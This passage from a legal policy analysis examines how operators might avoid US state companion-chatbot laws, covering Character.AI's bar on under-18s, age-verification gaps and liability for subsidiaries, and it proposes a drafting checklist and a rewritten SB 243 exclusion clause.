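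LB 1083 didn't define "active" or specify where the users had to be. Nebraska has only about two million residents, so counting only Nebraskans would have exempted almost every product. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* (2026) gives a different threshold, 10 million monthly users in the United States, which would have exempted the friend app without any split.

Outsiders can't easily check a user count either. LB 1083 told the attorney general, when updating certain definitions, to consider whether outsiders could verify who was covered. But the attorney general could update the definition of "large chatbot provider" but not that of "covered chatbot", which contained the one-million figure.

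HB 286 had a simpler gap. According to BillTrack50, its duties fell on frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most powerful models, if they had at least $500 million in yearly revenue. WritingPartners' *H.B. 286 Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the bill counted child-safety risks only from chatbots that such a developer operated itself. If a start-up with five million users ran its chatbot on a licensed model, the start-up would have been exempt because it trained no frontier model, and the model's developer would have been exempt for that chatbot because it didn't operate it.

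Neither bill passed. HB 286 stalled on the House floor after the White House called it "unfixable" (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance*), and it failed on 6 March. In Nebraska, a committee voted to replace the whole text of LB 1083 with a different bill on human-like chatbots, and the Legislature postponed it indefinitely on 17 April (LegiScan, 2026, *NE LB1083*). The governor had already signed the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act on 14 April as part of another bill (Ungovr, 2026, *Nebraska*).

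There is a fair argument for sparing small companies the cost of audits. California's Adam's Law gives them more time before their first audit, so staying small delays that one duty, but the law still covers the product.

### What operators have actually done

Most of these evasion routes are still predictions. Many companion laws don't take effect until 2027, and no regulator appears to have accused an operator of redesigning a chatbot to avoid a companion definition. But companies have changed how they describe their products and whom they allow to use them.

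Character.AI tried to move from an "AI companion" to a "role-playing platform", according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told *Wired* in an interview quoted by Futurism that the app made clear it was role-play and entertainment, so that nobody would take a character for an "actual companion". But eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, describes the company's marketing as "AI that feels alive".

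The change of label is documented, but there is no proof that the company made it to avoid a law. The label would have helped under Utah's HB 438, but it does little under SB 243's capability test.

Changing the label also carries a legal risk, because consumer protection law forbids misleading descriptions of any product. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) reports that the Texas attorney general has investigated Character.AI and other companies for misleadingly suggesting that they offer legitimate mental health care. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) predicts that other states will adapt Kentucky's legal theories to their own statutes. If the friend app's operator called it a productivity tool while its product plans described a devoted partner, the new label could itself violate consumer protection law.

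Meta has blocked minors from one product, AI Studio, where Instagram users create characters. 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* describes tests in which accounts registered to under-18s could no longer open it. The change followed investigations by the *Wall Street Journal*, so publicity explains it at least as well as any statute.

### Character.AI's bar on under-18s

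On 29 October 2025, sixteen days after Governor Newsom signed SB 243, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). The company was also facing lawsuits and referred publicly to questions about how teenagers should use such chats, so it is unknown how much the law contributed.

If the company succeeds in barring minors, it achieves what legislators wanted, because a 14-year-old can no longer have the conversations that worried them. Adults can still talk to its affectionate characters, so SB 243 still applies and the company still needs a protocol for suicidal thoughts.

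In a complaint filed in January 2026, Kentucky alleges that Character.AI's age limit doesn't work because it applies only to users who report being under 18, and children get round it with a false birthdate. Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, also warns that users enter their own date of birth and can easily fake it. Character.AI had promised a new system for checking ages, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the system the day after the announcement.

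A ban on minors with a weak age check can leave some teenagers worse off than no ban. SB 243's original rules for minors applied only to users the operator knew were minors. A 15-year-old who gave her real age would have received break reminders and had little reason to lie. Under a ban, she has to lie to keep her companion, and the company then treats her as an adult. Character.AI has more than 20 million monthly users, according to Kentucky's complaint. If 2 million of them were minors and a quarter of those lied about their age, 500,000 children would still be using the chats without the protections meant for them.

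California has begun to close this gap. From 2027, parents will be able to set a child's phone or computer to send apps the child's age bracket, and developers must treat it as the main evidence of age. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that this stops developers from ignoring the fact that some users are children.

The company also kept a product for teenagers called Stories, in which users choose how the characters and plot progress. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* presents it as an effort to keep young users, and Kentucky alleges that minors can use it to set up explicit and romantic scenes. If a teenager only picks from options, Stories probably falls outside SB 243, which requires a natural language interface. Excluding it is reasonable where attachment is the concern, since someone choosing between two endings isn't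 confiding in anyone. But if the company let users type to the characters, still calling the product a story would be evasion.

The same distinction applies to the bar as a whole. An operator complies with the law's purpose by actually turning children away, and evades it when its records merely show no children.

### Firms that remove memory and warmth to be safe

Cautious companies may restrict their chatbots more than they need to. Crowell's 2025 alert suggested that companies consider limiting what their chatbots can do. It listed shopping assistants that remember preferences, bank bots that help customers manage stress, and "study buddy" chatbots among the products that California's law might cover. A commentary in Innovation & Tech Today warns companies against giving a chatbot abilities beyond its intended purpose, such as unnecessary memory of users.

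This advice is rational under a capability test, but it makes the products worse for customers. A shop's bot no longer has a record of last month's complaint, so the customer has to explain it again. A study buddy stops encouraging a pupil who is about to give up. So far, the evidence that companies are removing features consists mainly of advice from lawyers and commentators, and no public figures exist on how many features they have removed because of a companion law.

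Removing warmth may not even protect a company legally, because a chatbot can seem human without anyone designing it to. Teo and colleagues also argue that a companion needs some human-likeness to be useful at all, and that the benefits and harms of human-likeness presumably grow together. A company that removes warmth could therefore make its chatbot much less useful, and a court might still call it human-like.

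An operator may make the same change out of caution or to evade the law. Drafters can reduce the incentive in both cases with graduated duties, so that dropping emotional questions, for example, ends one duty instead of all of them. The definition could also ignore memory that a chatbot uses only for a task the user has set or to detect danger. That would create new disputes, because operators would have a reason to claim that anything a user confided was stored for a task.

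### What the remedies cost in certainty

A test of actual use is the hardest to evade by changing words. Suppose a law covered any chatbot that at least 5% of its monthly users, or at least 50,000 of them, regularly used for company. The results for three products would be:

| Product | Monthly users | Users who seek company | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small friend app | 20,000 | 18,000 (90%) | Yes, by share |
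| General assistant | 500 million | 5 million (1%) | Yes, by number |
| Shop's support bot | 200,000 | 40 (0.02%) | No |

However, the operator can't know the answer before launch and can find out only by sorting private conversations into personal and non-personal ones. A grace period would solve the timing problem, but the sorting would create a record of what users would least want a company to catalogue.

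Foreseeable use is a better basis for coverage because an operator can test for it before launch. Some uncertainty remains, as with Connecticut's rule on foreseeable harms, because the range of what a company should foresee keeps growing.

Making the operator prove that an exclusion applies reduces legal certainty less than any other remedy. American courts often put that burden on whoever claims an exception, so writing it into the statute mainly avoids arguments over who bears it. It is also fair, because the operator holds the transcripts and test results. Small firms would have to keep records that they might otherwise throw away.

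Article 48 excludes a bot only if it is "unable to respond" on other topics, a condition that is easy to check but hard for engineers to guarantee. Limiting the condition to foreseeable use would help, but lawyers would then argue over which attempts to lead a bot off topic were foreseeable.

Rule-making power lets a regulator respond to new designs without waiting for the legislature. New York's attorney general can add to Article 48's list of features, so an operator that complies in January may have to change its product later. Nebraska's LB 1083 had a useful way to limit this problem. Before changing a definition, the attorney general would have had to consider whether companies could tell in advance if they were covered, how simple that was to determine, and what thresholds other states used.

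New York's remedy for underfunded subsidiaries is more unusual. Under Article 48, a court must hold affiliated companies jointly liable if it finds that they arranged their corporate structure "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and that the arrangement obstructs recovery. The state can then collect the whole sum from any of them. Suppose the friend app's subsidiary has $200,000, its parent collects the subscriptions, and a court orders the subsidiary to pay $5 million. If the court makes both findings, the state can collect the remaining $4.8 million from the parent.

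The clause creates little uncertainty for ordinary companies, because a group that set up its subsidiary years earlier for tax reasons has a good defense. But the state has to prove purpose, usually from internal documents. The article doesn't define "affiliated", whereas LB 1083 defined an affiliate by common control. The clause also leaves out unrelated companies, so it wouldn't make a developer pay for an independent shell company that licensed its model. It deals only with who pays, so it can't bring an excluded product back under the law.

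### A checklist for drafters

1. Base coverage on foreseeable use by ordinary users, and treat advertising as evidence.
2. Make sure that removing one feature doesn't end every duty.
3. Attach the protocol for suicidal thoughts to the widest definition in the law.
4. Treat personas that an operator hosts or recommends as its own.
5. Ignore limits that exist only in the terms of use.
6. Make the operator prove any exclusion, and protect referrals to crisis services.
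7. Count users and revenue across affiliates, and use size to adjust duties instead of coverage.
8. Give the regulator power to update the list of features, with public notice and time to comply.
9. Try the text on real products before the vote, including some that it should leave alone.

### One clause rewritten

SB 243's exclusion for bots "used only for" customer service and other business purposes, which LegiScan's *CA SB243* reproduces, has two faults. Read literally, one lonely customer can defeat it, and it omits education. A replacement might read:

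> A chatbot is not a companion chatbot if its operator shows that, in reasonably foreseeable use:
>
> (a) the chatbot responds only on subjects that the operator has specified, and those subjects do not include the user's emotions, personal relationships or mental health; and
>
> (b) the chatbot does not present itself as the user's friend, partner, relative or confidant.
>
> A limit that appears only in terms of use is not evidence of (a). Ordinary courtesy, or referring a user to emergency or crisis services, does not affect this exclusion.

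| Sample product | Excluded? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Friend app | No | It talks about anything and presents itself as a friend |
| Shop's support bot | Yes, while limited to orders and returns | An apology for a late parcel is ordinary courtesy |
| General assistant with memory | No | It has no specified subjects |
| Game character | Only if she keeps to the game and isn't the player's friend or partner | The loyal ally fails (b), but a guide who explains quests passes |
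| Wellness app | No | Its subject is the user's mood |

Without the second half of (a), the wellness app would be excluded, because its operator could specify stress as the subject. Products that aren't excluded have duties under SB 243 only if they also meet its core definition. The general assistant very probably meets it, and the wellness app arguably does.

The new wording is weakest when applied to the game character. If the player is a knight and the ally is the knight's wife, a studio could argue that she is the knight's partner and not the user's. Sewell Setzer confided in a fictional character, so a careful drafter would add "whether or not as part of a story" to (b). That would settle the point, but romance games would lose the exclusion.

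An office assistant that answers questions on any topic would also lose its current exclusion and would need a separate clause, like the one in Adam's Law for chatbots offered only to workers. A tutor for all school subjects would benefit, provided it steers personal talk back to the lesson.

The phrase "ordinary courtesy" will also cause disputes. The shop's bot can tell the widower that it is sorry about his wife. If it goes on to ask how he is coping, and does the same for other bereaved customers, it is discussing the user's emotions and the shop loses the exclusion. The shop could check for this before launch by having a tester mention a death in the family.
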